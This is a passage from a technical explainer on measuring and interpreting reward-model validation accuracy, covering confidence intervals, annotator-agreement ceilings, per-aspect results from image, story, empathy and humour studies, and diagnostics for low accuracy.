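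Neither method makes people fully consistent. When the researchers repeated 30 pairs, individual experts gave the same answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time.

### How many held-out pairs are enough?

A measured accuracy also contains luck, because the validation set is only a sample of possible pairs. If a model orders a share $q$ of $N$ independent pairs correctly, an approximate 95% interval is

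$$q \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}}.$$

| Pairs | Interval around a measured 57% |
|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 500 | ±4.3 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

With 200 pairs, an accuracy of 57% is barely distinguishable from guessing. With 500, the model is almost certainly better than chance, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from 53% to 61%. Halving that range takes four times as many pairs.

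The formula gives too narrow an interval when pairs share a prompt. Zhu and colleagues have 480 pairs for each criterion, six from each of 80 prompts. If all 480 were independent, the interval around 57% would be ±4.4 points. If the six pairs for each prompt always had the same result, there would be only 80 independent results, and the interval would be ±10.8 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between, and a developer can estimate it by resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs.

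Accuracy can also vary widely between parts of one validation set. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had released. These are their results for two of the annotation batches:

| Reward model | Batch 11 | Batch 13 | All validation pairs |
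|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 50.8% | 77.1% | 62.8% |
| 2.8 billion | 60.3% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| 6.9 billion | 65.3% | 74.5% | 68.9% |

The largest model scored 65.3% on batch 11, so disagreement between people doesn't explain the smallest model's failure on the same pairs. Someone who had only the smallest model's score might have concluded that people's preferences were random. The highest possible accuracy can't be lower than the accuracy a model has already reached, so a model's score is a useful check on any estimate of that ceiling. The score has to come from enough pairs, and the developer must not have chosen the model by its score on them.

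Huang and colleagues report that the smallest model's accuracy had a spread of about one point on batch 11 and 1.6 points on batch 13 across four training runs tested on the same pairs. These figures don't include the variation from which pairs happened to be in each batch, so they can't replace the interval above.

Accuracy also varied with the strength of people's preferences. The validation data records each annotator's confidence as a number from 1 to 9. The largest model scored 76.5% on pairs marked 9, but only 58.9% on those marked 4 and 58.1% on those marked 6. Huang and colleagues were puzzled that it also scored 79.5% on pairs marked 1, which they took to mean very low confidence. More likely, the scale runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other, with the close calls in the middle. The same reward model will score lower on a validation set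 with more close calls. Lv and colleagues deliberately built such a set by keeping only the two best reports for each query.

### Reporting a result

A useful report of validation accuracy gives the accuracy itself, its interval, the ceiling, and the share of the distance from 50% to the ceiling that the model has covered:

$$\text{share covered} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 50\%}{\text{ceiling} - 50\%}.$$

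The ceiling has to be calculated for the kind of label the validation set uses, whether that is one person's choice per pair or a majority vote. Zhu and colleagues also recommend reporting accuracy separately for unanimous, 4–1 and 3–2 pairs. A model that does badly on unanimous pairs has room to improve, whatever the overall ceiling is.

The test set in the research-report study was about a tenth of the 5,651 pairs, or roughly 565. The study would therefore report an accuracy of 65.7%, plus or minus 3.9 points, and a ceiling for majority labels between 71.4% and 92.1%. That accuracy covers between 37% and 73% of the distance from chance (50%) to the ceiling, or between 28% and 92% after allowing for sampling error in the accuracy. More test pairs would narrow the interval around the accuracy, and more votes on each pair would help to locate the ceiling.

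## Which aspects do reward models predict well, and which badly?

The fairest way to compare aspects is to have the same people judge the same pairs on each aspect, then train the same kind of model on each set of judgements. Comparing accuracies from different datasets is much less reliable. For example, the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' smallest reward model differed by 26 points between two batches of Reddit summaries, even though the aspect was the same.

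### Four judgements of the same images

The largest comparison of this kind comes from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, used nine image generators to make 607,541 images and arranged them into 918,315 pairs. Annotators scored both images in a pair from 1 to 5 on four questions:

- aesthetics, which covers composition, colour, lighting and style
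- detail, which covers texture and sharpness, and whether hands, faces or objects are distorted
- alignment, meaning how well the image matches the prompt
- overall quality.

The researchers turned these scores into preferences, counting equal scores as ties. Three people judged each pair and the researchers averaged the results, so the labels should be more consistent than one person's choices. They did not publish an agreement rate. They kept 10,000 pairs for testing, enough to keep the sampling error below one percentage point in either direction.

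| Model | Aesthetics | Alignment | Detail | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 68.1% | 82.7% | 61.7% | 63.7% |
| Aesthetic Score | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.3% | 62.9% |
| ImageReward | 74.8% | 75.3% | 58.3% | 67.5% |
| PickScore | 71.0% | 70.9% | 56.7% | 69.5% |
| Shared model, not told the aspect | 71.8% | 73.0% | 58.8% | 74.1% |
| Separate model for each aspect | 80.5% | 79.7% | 76.8% | 73.5% |
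| Shared model, told the aspect | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 74.2% |

The first four models already existed. CLIP score measures how well an image fits a text, and Aesthetic Score predicts how attractive people will find an image. ImageReward and PickScore were trained on overall preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained the last three models on their own pairs.

On detail, the existing scorers reached only 57% to 62% accuracy, while the separate detail model reached 76.8% and the shared model 85.2% on the same pairs. Disagreement between annotators therefore doesn't explain the existing scorers' low accuracy. These scorers give each image a single score that mostly reflects qualities other than detail, so an image with beautiful light and a badly drawn hand can get a high score from all of them.

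Neither CLIP score nor Aesthetic Score was trained on these judgements, yet each came within about a point of the best model on the aspect it was built for, and was far worse on the others. A developer who wants to predict alignment or aesthetics may already have a good scorer, but detail seems to need its own labels.

The results don't support any ranking of the three aspects, because detail was the hardest to predict with separate models and the easiest with the shared model. The shared model predicted aesthetics and alignment equally well, and the separate models' accuracies on them were less than a point apart, although aesthetics sounds much more like a matter of taste. The only consistent result is that both approaches did worst on overall quality.

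A few of these figures look like copying errors, so small differences in the results deserve some caution. HPS and HPS v2, two other scorers that Zhang and colleagues tested, have accuracies within 0.01 points of each other on all four questions, although they differ by up to ten points on other datasets. HPS v2's accuracies on aesthetics and alignment are also exactly 10.00 points below the shared model's.

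### Is it best to train the models separately?

Zhang and colleagues' shared model beat the separate ones by 3.3 points on aesthetics, 4.2 on alignment and 8.4 on detail, but by only 0.7 on overall quality. The shared model uses a list of words that describe each aspect, such as "light", "color" and "tone" for aesthetics, or "quantity", "position" and "number" for alignment. It compares this list with the prompt, hides the prompt words that have little to do with the aspect, and scores the image against the rest. It therefore scores aesthetics mainly against words such as "pink" and "bright", and alignment mainly against words such as "inside" and "background". Liu and colleagues had a similar aim when they made their video model compute its visual-quality score before reading the prompt.

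Without this mechanism, the shared network scored only 58.8% on detail, so most of its success on detail came from being able to score each aspect differently, which separate models can also do. Zhang and colleagues think the shared model did even better than separate models because it learned from four labels per pair instead of one. This is plausible, because a network that learns to detect distorted hands when scoring one aspect can use that ability when scoring another.

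However, better-trained separate models might close much of the gap. The alignment model scored three points lower than CLIP score, although it started from a CLIP model and was trained on nearly 900,000 labelled pairs. The aesthetics model scored lower than Aesthetic Score. Models trained on that much relevant data should at least have matched off-the-shelf scorers.

In a different experiment, sharing made little difference to accuracy. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, trained image generators with DPO, which needs no separate reward model. The trained generator can still act as one. Rearranging the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives

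$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x,$$

so an image has a high implicit reward if training has made the generator more likely to produce it. The last term is the same for both images in a pair and cancels out.

Jang and colleagues used about 180,000 pairs to train their smaller generator. Each pair had five labels: one person's overall choice, and the verdicts of four automatic scorers. They trained a specialist generator on each label, and a single shared generator with a method they call MCDPO. During training, the shared generator receives a list stating which image won on each label. This table shows how often the implicit rewards agreed with each label:

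| Label | Specialist | Shared generator |
|---|---|---|
| Human choice | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| PickScore | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 67.1% | 66.2% |
| HPS v2 | 58.2% | 55.0% |
| CLIP | 59.9% | 59.4% |

The averages are 60.8% for the specialists and 60.2% for the shared generator. Both are low, and human disagreement can't be the reason for four of the labels. CLIP always gives the same result for the same two images, so a model could in principle predict its results with 100% accuracy, but the generator trained on them matched only 59.9%. The generator was weak at judging images, so the table isn't evidence of how subjective each aspect is.

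The shared generator produced better images, at least according to automatic scorers. Its images won 91.8% of comparisons on the aesthetic scorer, against 88.0% for the aesthetic specialist, and 57.6% on CLIP, against 49.2% for the CLIP specialist. But in shared training, an aspect that is easy to learn can crowd out a harder one. Jang and colleagues counter this by randomly hiding some labels during training. When they trained without hiding labels, the aesthetic win rate rose to 96.0% and the CLIP win rate fell to 49.2%.

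A third option is to train separate reward models and merge them afterwards. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) did this for Chinese legal writing, with one reward model for style, one for legal content (the parties, facts, statutes and decision) and one for the chain of reasoning. All three started from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The labels came from rubrics instead of annotators. For style, a program measured how far a text's vocabulary, sentence lengths and common phrases differed from those of real court judgments. A language model scored the legal content, and either fixed rules or a language model scored the reasoning.

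To merge the models, Cai and colleagues added up the changes that training had made to each one's parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + (\theta_{\text{style}} - \theta_0) + (\theta_{\text{content}} - \theta_0) + (\theta_{\text{reasoning}} - \theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original language model. The three sets of changes were almost perpendicular to each other, with average cosine similarities of at most 0.03, so there was some reason to hope they wouldn't interfere.

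| | Style | Legal content | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Separate reward model | 81.8 | 66.3 | 50.5 |
| Merged reward model | 69.8 | 65.8 | 46.8 |

Only the style column reports pairwise accuracy, for telling a reference text from a model-generated one. The other two columns give the legal benchmark score of the answer the reward model chose from five. The columns therefore can't show which aspect is easiest to predict, but they do show how much merging reduced performance. The merged model kept 97% of the separate model's advantage over random choice for legal content, 62% for style and only 28% for reasoning, even though the merged changes were nearly perpendicular.

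Specialised models did not always score higher than general ones. Skywork-Qwen, a general reward model of the same size trained on far more data, scored 68.0 on legal content, higher than the specialised legal model. On reasoning it scored 50.2, almost level with the specialised model.

These experiments give developers good reason to collect a separate judgement and produce a separate score for each aspect, but little reason to use separate networks. One network that is given the aspect to score can do about as well, or better. Separate networks are easier to replace individually, so the developer of a song generator could replace the model for lyric accuracy without changing the one for musicality. Merging finished models is riskier, and the merged model needs testing on every aspect.

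### Stories

Reward models have done fairly well at predicting which of two stories readers prefer. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) paired stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts, and counted the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. A Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 43,827 pairs, picked the preferred story in 78% of 2,480 test pairs, which were made up of later stories. The best language model without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked it in 73%, and small ones in 56% to 60%.

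Much of this success depended on how Fein and colleagues chose the pairs. They dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs whose totals were within 25% of each other, which removed many close calls. They also kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, so that it hadn't won merely by being visible for longer. Always choosing the longer story would have been right for about 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed more pairs until length no longer predicted which story was preferred.

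They then trained a smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, on less carefully filtered data and tested it on the same benchmark. With 395,000 pairs that ignored posting time, accuracy levelled off at about 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that took account of posting time but not length, it levelled off at about 70%, and the model had learned to favour long stories. Both sets were much larger than the filtered one but led to lower accuracy. A developer should therefore check what else could have influenced the labels before deciding that an aspect is hard to predict.

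The 78% is also not a reliable guide to accuracy on new material. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 crowdworkers compared these pairs, they chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 78%, because an upvote total combines many readers' opinions and is easier to predict than one reader's choice. Still, a larger gap would have been reassuring, since each pair contained the highest and lowest scoring of 64 stories.

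*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) breaks its results down by aspect. The reward model has to pick the best story in each of 1,133 sets of four, so guessing gives 25%. In 509 sets, a person wrote one story and language models wrote the other three, and annotators confirmed that the person's story was the best. In the rest, language models wrote all four stories. Language models also ranked the stories in most of these sets, and annotators checked the rankings. Annotators ranked the stories themselves in the 230 sets on which the models strongly disagreed.

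Each set is labelled with the aspect on which its best story stood out most, according to scores from language models. The 78.8% result for creativity is therefore how often the reward model picked the best story when that story stood out most for its creativity, not how often it can tell which story is more creative.

| Model | Coherence | Creativity | Characterisation | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
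| GPT-4o, no special training | 63.4% | 63.7% | 66.0% | 73.3% | 67.6% |
| Trained from Llama | 64.5% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 53.8% | 67.7% |
| Trained from Qwen | 77.5% | 78.8% | 71.6% | 74.2% | 69.1% |
| Trained from Qwen, one data source replaced | 82.3% | 70.4% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 75.0% |
| Number of sets | 265 | 292 | 215 | 225 | 136 |

Xia and colleagues trained the Llama and Qwen models on the same roughly 100,000 pairs, but relevance was the aspect Llama predicted most accurately and Qwen least accurately. For the last model in the table, they replaced the pairs labelled by readership, only about 6% of the data, with pairs in which a larger language model's story counted as better than a smaller one's. Creativity fell from first place to fourth, and relevance rose from last to third. The accuracy for relevance is based on only 136 sets, so its margin of error is about eight points in either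 direction, and some of these changes in rank are probably due to chance. The results don't establish whether creativity or relevance is easier to judge.

Over all the sets, the Qwen model picked the best story 75.0% of the time. Picking the best of four is harder than ordering a pair, and if the scores of the best story and the others follow bell curves of equal width, 75% on sets of four corresponds to about 88% on pairs. But that doesn't make the model a better judge of fiction than the one trained on Reddit stories, because a model that could only recognise human writing would get the 509 sets with a human-written winner right. The stories the Qwen model chose had more uneven sentence lengths than the correct answers, and Xia and colleagues suggest that it may treat this trait of human writing as a sign of quality. Many general reward models seem to have the opposite bias. Several scored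 below the 25% expected by chance, and one scored 14.9%, which takes a consistent preference for the wrong stories. Some reward models also do little better than chance on other tests of writing quality.

### Empathy and human-likeness

The highest accuracies come from reward models for a companionship chatbot, but they depend heavily on where the labels came from. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained two generative reward models, one for human-likeness and one for empathy.

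The human-likeness model predicts whether a person or a language model wrote a reply, not which reply people prefer. Each label records who wrote the reply, so a model can learn from the labels even though people can disagree about how human a reply sounds. A version that saw only the reply was right 90.8% of the time, and one that also saw the conversation was right 89.5% of the time. Leading language models given only instructions scored between 42% and 51%.

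The researchers also tested both versions on replies that had fooled language-model judges during earlier training. The version given only the reply was 90.6% accurate, and the version given the conversation was 31.3% accurate. Despite its lower accuracy on both tests, the version given the conversation worked in RLHF. The reply-only version was unusable because the policy learned to write natural-sounding replies that made no sense in the conversation.

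For empathy, the researchers worried that annotators would judge replies by what they themselves would want to hear. So they had Gemini 2.5 Pro infer what each user needed, write five replies ranging from poor to excellent, and rewrite weaker ones into an ideal "golden" version. The person who annotated the original conversation checked the results. Each training pair consisted of a golden reply and one with a lower grade.

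A 32-billion-parameter reward model for empathy ordered 93.3% of held-out pairs correctly when they came from the same annotators as the training data. The model's accuracy fell to 69.0% on replies written by a different language model, Kimi K2. An 8-billion-parameter model fell from 83.2% to 53.5%, close to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 92.0% of the new pairs correctly when given a very long prompt, so they were still predictable. The smaller models had probably learned, in part, to recognise how Gemini writes a golden reply. Judged on the first test alone, empathy would seem easier to predict than whether a picture matches its prompt.

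### Humour

Models can also predict humour with high accuracy, given suitable pairs. Every week, *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers submit more than 6,000 captions. The public rates captions as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny, and these ratings are used to rank them. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could tell a caption ranked in the top ten from one ranked between 1,000 and 1,009. In earlier work, versions of GPT-4 had reached about 67% accuracy.

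Part of the problem was that the models worked from written descriptions of the cartoons, and 89 of the 379 descriptions that GPT-4o had produced contained mistakes. One described a snake swallowing a calf-like animal as a turtle with a snake's tongue. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 73%. Giving it explanations of the jokes by o1-preview, an early reasoning model, raised accuracy to 76%, although explanations by GPT-4o itself lowered it to 71%.

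Learning the audience's taste helped most. A model fine-tuned on the public's rankings for 279 of the cartoons reached 82.4% on the other 100. Even with the faulty descriptions, a fine-tuned model reached 81.3%. Instructions to imitate various kinds of *New Yorker* reader had made little difference. A humour expert judged that o1-preview explained more than 85% of the jokes well, so the remaining difficulty lay more in predicting whether this audience would find them funny than in understanding them.

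Zhou and colleagues describe the result as expert level, although they also mention an expert accuracy of 90%. The task is much easier than predicting which of two captions one person will find funnier, because the captions are about a thousand places apart and each rank averages many voters' tastes. The researchers say fine-tuning also helped on a harder version, which compared captions ranked 30 to 39 with captions ranked 300 to 309.

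### Are concrete aspects easier?

Reward models seem to predict overall quality less well than single aspects of it, but there is little evidence that they predict concrete aspects better than matters of taste. On Zhang and colleagues' image data, separate models were at least 3.3 points less accurate on overall quality than on any single aspect, and the shared model was at least 9.6 points less accurate. Wu and colleagues' overall-preference model was also much less accurate than their completeness model, though a program had labelled the completeness pairs.

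Overall preference should be harder to predict than individual aspects when those aspects conflict. Annotators can agree that one image has better lighting and the other has fewer distortions, but still disagree about which image is better because they care about different things. If one output is better in every respect, overall preference should be no harder to predict than the individual aspects. The gap in accuracy will therefore depend on how often the aspects conflict in a particular dataset.

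This pattern holds only for models that have learned the aspect in question. All the existing image scorers predicted overall quality better than detail, by 2 to 13 points.

Concrete aspects were not consistently easier to predict than matters of taste. In the image study, aesthetics was as predictable as alignment with the prompt, and the people, pairs and models were the same for both. In the story study, the best model did worst on relevance to the premise, which is arguably the most concrete of the five aspects. The humour model's 82.4% is higher than the 79.7% that a separate model reached on image alignment, although comparing the two figures shows little.

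Differences in how researchers choose pairs could easily hide a real difference between aspects or create a false one. Pairing captions ranked a thousand places apart, or stories with very different upvote totals, leaves out most close calls, and combining many votes removes much of the remaining noise. A better comparison would match the aspects for difficulty, for example by using only pairs on which all annotators agreed. If a reward model still did worse on aesthetics than on alignment, disagreement between annotators probably wouldn't explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues had three people judge every pair on every aspect, so their data could support this test, but they report accuracy only for all pairs together.

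## What makes validation accuracy low, and how can the causes be told apart?

Suppose a reward model for musicality orders only 62% of held-out pairs correctly. This could have several causes, each with its own test. Annotators may have chosen carelessly, had different tastes, or interpreted "musicality" differently. The two songs in each pair may have been too similar. Or the labels may be fine, but the reward model may have had too few of them or too little capacity to learn from them.

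| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator error | Ask the same people about the same pairs again | They often contradict themselves |
| Differences in taste | Compare agreement within and between groups | People agree more within their group than across groups |
| Vague criterion | Rewrite the instructions and collect new labels for the same pairs | Agreement rises |
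| Too little data or too weak a model | Plot accuracy against data and model size | Accuracy is still rising at the end of the curve |
| Outputs too alike | Group pairs by strength of preference | Accuracy is low on close pairs and high on the rest |

Careless choices, differing tastes, vague instructions and near-identical outputs all make people disagree, which lowers the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. Too little data or too weak a model keeps accuracy below that ceiling without lowering it. Several causes can act together, so finding one doesn't rule out the others.

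### Annotator error

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, includes a small relabelling test. Ten participants compared the same responses to their own questions again after three days, and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their choice 74% of the time where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons that gap could be chance. If 68% is typical, even a perfect model of each person's tastes could match only about 68% to 80% of their choices.

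Random errors do most of their damage in the validation set. If a fraction $e$ of the validation labels are wrong and the model orders a share $q$ of pairs correctly, its measured accuracy is

$$q(1-e) + (1-q)e = q - e(2q-1).$$

A reward model that is really right 80% of the time will score 74% if one validation label in ten is wrong. The same errors in the training data lower accuracy much less, because they weaken the preference that the model learns without reversing it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped randomly chosen labels in a public set of chatbot comparisons before training reward models of two sizes on them. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and the smaller model still scored above 61% with 30% swapped. A developer who can collect extra votes should therefore use them on the validation set first.

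Labeling mistakes do more harm when they cluster on close calls. When Wu swapped the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the reward signal almost disappeared. Swapping the labels on the clearest 30% left it largely intact.

People also contradict themselves when they have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe an annotator who rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical content clearly different ratings, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no real basis for a preference. Collecting more votes on such content would only add more random votes. It would be better to let annotators say they have no preference, or to drop the item.

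Averaging over more annotators removes their errors only if the errors are equally likely to be too high or too low. In a dataset rating the harmfulness of prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Part of this difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if careless annotators are more lenient, adding more of them will lower the average score.

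Asking annotators to explain their choices is a poor substitute for asking them the same question twice. In another experiment, Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot responses, then sometimes showed them the rejected response as though they had chosen it. Participants didn't notice 91% of these swaps, and some gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected.

### Differences in taste

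Suppose 70% of jazz listeners and 40% of pop listeners prefer song A. Two listeners from the same group will agree 55% of the time, averaged over the two groups, and two from different groups will agree 46% of the time. In general, if the shares that prefer A are $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$\text{agreement within groups} - \text{agreement between groups} = (p_1 - p_2)^2.$$

A 30-point difference in taste produces only a 9-point difference in agreement, so a small difference in agreement can come from a large difference in taste.

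*GRASP* (2023) provides measures for this comparison, including the ratio of agreement within a group to agreement between that group and everyone else. In one of its datasets, raters aged 18 to 30 agreed with each other slightly more than with other raters (a ratio of 1.07), while those aged 30 to 50 agreed with each other less than with others (0.85). People of similar age therefore don't necessarily share tastes. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024), which uses the same framework, also asks raters to predict how members of another group would answer.

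The framework includes a permutation test, which shuffles people's group labels at random to see how large a difference arises by chance. This step matters. The dataset in *Whose Gold?* has labels from two crowdworkers and two experts for each comparison. Where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the crowdworkers and experts named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. That looks like a difference between experts and crowdworkers, but it could arise without one. Suppose all four people come from a single population that splits 80 to 20 on every comparison. Ignoring ties, the rate of opposite winners would be

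$$\frac{2 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2^2}{(0.8^2 + 0.2^2)^2} \approx 11\%.$$

The experts disagreed often enough for this to be a concern, since two experts gave different labels to the same comparison 50.1% of the time.

If tastes differ between individuals but not between groups, comparing groups won't reveal the differences, and repeated answers from the same person are better evidence. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which collects people's preferences about how a robot should act, has participants annotate some scenarios twice and gives more weight to participants whose answers stay the same. Someone with unusual but steady tastes therefore keeps their full weight, whereas weighting by agreement with the majority would reduce it.

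### A vague criterion

Asking annotators the same question again can't reveal that they interpret it differently from one another. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could give the same answers a week later, and all three might agree completely about which response is more informative and which is more supportive.

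To test for this, a developer can rewrite the instructions, have new annotators label the same pairs, and measure agreement again. Half of the new annotators should get the old instructions, so that the effect of changing annotators isn't mistaken for an effect of the wording.

The existing labels may show where the instructions need work. When Zhao and colleagues had experts compare Chinese paintings, some experts never declared a tie and others did so in up to 25.7% of comparisons. When the experts rated paintings from 1 to 5, one gave the lowest or highest score to 10% of paintings and another to 81%. Instructions that say how close two paintings must be to count as tied, or what a 5 looks like, could remove some of this variation without changing anyone's opinion of a painting.

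In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) look for differences in interpretation by fitting a simple model to each annotator's labels. They first mark which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text. The model then learns which concepts make that annotator call a text unsafe. A similar analysis of song comparisons might find that one annotator's choices follow the singing and another's follow the rhythm.

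It wouldn't establish whether these two annotators understand "musicality" differently or value different things. Oesterling and colleagues recommend clearer wording when the problem is ambiguity, and deliberation when it is a difference in values. They concede that the two overlap, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

Higher agreement among annotators doesn't prove that new instructions are better. If a developer redefined musicality as "fewer wrong notes", annotators would probably agree much more, and the reward model's accuracy would rise. But the labels would no longer cover melody or feeling. To guard against this, the developer can ask ordinary listeners, without giving them a definition, which songs are more musical, and check whether they pick the same songs that win under the new definition.

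### Too little data or too weak a model

A developer can train the reward model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the training pairs, then test each version on the same held-out pairs. If accuracy still rises with each doubling, more data will probably help. The developer can repeat this with larger models to test whether the original was too small. Huang and colleagues' smallest model was too weak, since their larger ones did better on the same Reddit summaries.

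Comparing accuracy on the training pairs with accuracy on held-out pairs helps to tell the causes apart. If training accuracy is far higher, the model has enough capacity to memorise its examples and needs more of them. If both are low, the model may be too weak, or the labels may contradict each other.

A flat curve is harder to interpret, because accuracy can level off well below the ceiling. Flawed labels can cause this, as with Fein and colleagues' story pairs, which were built without accounting for posting time. Missing information can too, as with Wu and colleagues' relevance model, which was not given the annotators' reference answers. More of the same data would not have helped in either case.

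### Outputs that are too alike

If accuracy is low because the outputs are too alike, it should still be high on pairs where people have a strong preference and low where their preference is weak. Huang and colleagues' largest model showed this pattern on Reddit summaries. The remedy is to sample more varied outputs or accept that some pairs are ties.

Developers often leave weak preferences out of the test set, which makes accuracies hard to compare. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports an accuracy of 72.8%, but only on the 291 comparisons in which participants had called one option "much better". The full set also contained hundreds of slight preferences and 148 ties.

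The difference in quality between two models doesn't reliably show how close their outputs are in quality. In *Whose Gold?*, the expert and crowd majorities disagreed on 48% of comparisons between closely matched models and 51% of those between models far apart in quality.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of similarity more directly. They sorted 150 pairs of chatbot responses by whether the responses were paraphrases of each other and by whether the prompt had one correct answer or several. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. The correlation was almost the same for paraphrases (0.63) as for other pairs (0.64).

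This is only weak evidence that similarity doesn't matter. There were just 26 paraphrased pairs, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Correlation is also less sensitive than accuracy to small errors near an even split. If a reward model predicts a 52–48 split when the true split is 48–52, it is off by only four points, but the prediction counts as wrong when measuring accuracy.

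### Does knowing the user's criteria explain the errors?

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested seven general reward models on 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot responses. The comparisons covered everyday tasks with no single right answer, such as creative writing. The models predicted the votes with accuracies between 60.0% and 68.7%. Skill at judging correctness helped little. Two of the models scored 71.8% and 59.0% on a benchmark that mostly tests correctness, but 62.1% and 62.3% on the subjective tasks.

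Two annotators reviewed 50 of the comparisons and found both responses acceptable in over 92% of them. Jia and colleagues concluded that the users had wanted different things, and that a model would do better if it were given what each user wanted. LMArena doesn't record this, so they gave GPT-4o each pair without the vote and had it write one set of criteria favouring response A and another favouring response B. They then took the set favouring the response the user had voted for as that user's criteria.

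They then gave the criteria to Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and measured its accuracy on two test sets:

| Qwen3-4B | New topics | New kinds of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 59.5% | 65.1% |
| Fine-tuned, no criteria | 64.6% | 62.3% |
| Given the criteria for the chosen response | 86.2% | 86.6% |
| Fine-tuned, given the criteria for the chosen response | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| Fine-tuned, given the criteria for the rejected response | 97.5% | 97.0% |

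In the last row, a correct answer is the response that the criteria favour, which is the one the user rejected.

GPT-4o wrote the criteria by looking at the two responses, and the vote decided which set the model received, so the model could infer the vote from the criteria. The experiment therefore doesn't show that only about 3% of the votes were noise and the rest were taste. If every user had voted at random, the fine-tuned model would still have scored about 97% (see the last row).

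A small model could reliably match a description to the right response, so the low accuracy can't be explained by the responses being too alike for a model to tell apart. To find out how much of the remaining error came from differences in taste, researchers would have to ask users for their criteria before showing them any responses, or infer the criteria from each user's earlier votes. If using those criteria raised accuracy on new votes from 65% to 80%, the extra 15 points could not be noise.

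### Is disagreement error or real variety?

Researchers differ on how much of the disagreement between annotators reflects real preferences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that most of it does. They found conflicting preferences in 39% of the comparisons in one chatbot dataset and 24% in another. In a sample of these, they attributed more than three-quarters of the disagreements at least partly to factors such as the length or complexity of the responses, or ambiguous prompts. A response contained an error in only 14% of the sampled cases from the first dataset and 24% from the second.

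However, their list of causes has no category for careless annotation, so they could not have found it. They also inferred the reasons for disagreement from the responses, without asking the annotators. Many pairs of responses differ in length, and it is easy to mistake that difference for the cause of a disagreement that came from inattention.

Ghafouri and colleagues and *Aligning to Illusions* argue, by contrast, that many annotations don't record a stable preference at all. But Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 repeated items chosen because their ratings had changed a lot, so those items can't show how common the problem is. And the people in *Aligning to Illusions* who didn't notice a swapped response may still have had a good reason for their original choice.

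Random error and differences in taste can both cause disagreement in the same dataset, and asking the same people to judge the same pairs again shows how much each contributes. This matters because more votes per pair will average out random error, but where tastes differ, they only identify the majority preference more precisely. A model trained on the result won't reflect the minority's preferences.

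Reward models with nearly the same validation accuracy can differ in how well they detect disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* proposes a reward model that outputs an average score and a variance for each response, so that it can represent how much people disagree. On the first dataset, its validation accuracy was 66.4%, against 66.3% for a standard Bradley–Terry model. But given one contested and one uncontested pair, it identified the contested one 61.5% of the time, while the standard model did so 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

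### Why high accuracy can mislead

A reward model can also score well without measuring the intended aspect. If more complete answers tend to be longer, a model trained to judge completeness can do well by favoring longer answers. Length is then a shortcut feature, one that correlates with the aspect in the data but isn't the aspect itself. Models are especially likely to rely on shortcuts when labels are poor. As Wu swapped more labels at random, the correlation between response length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, which left the labels with no information.

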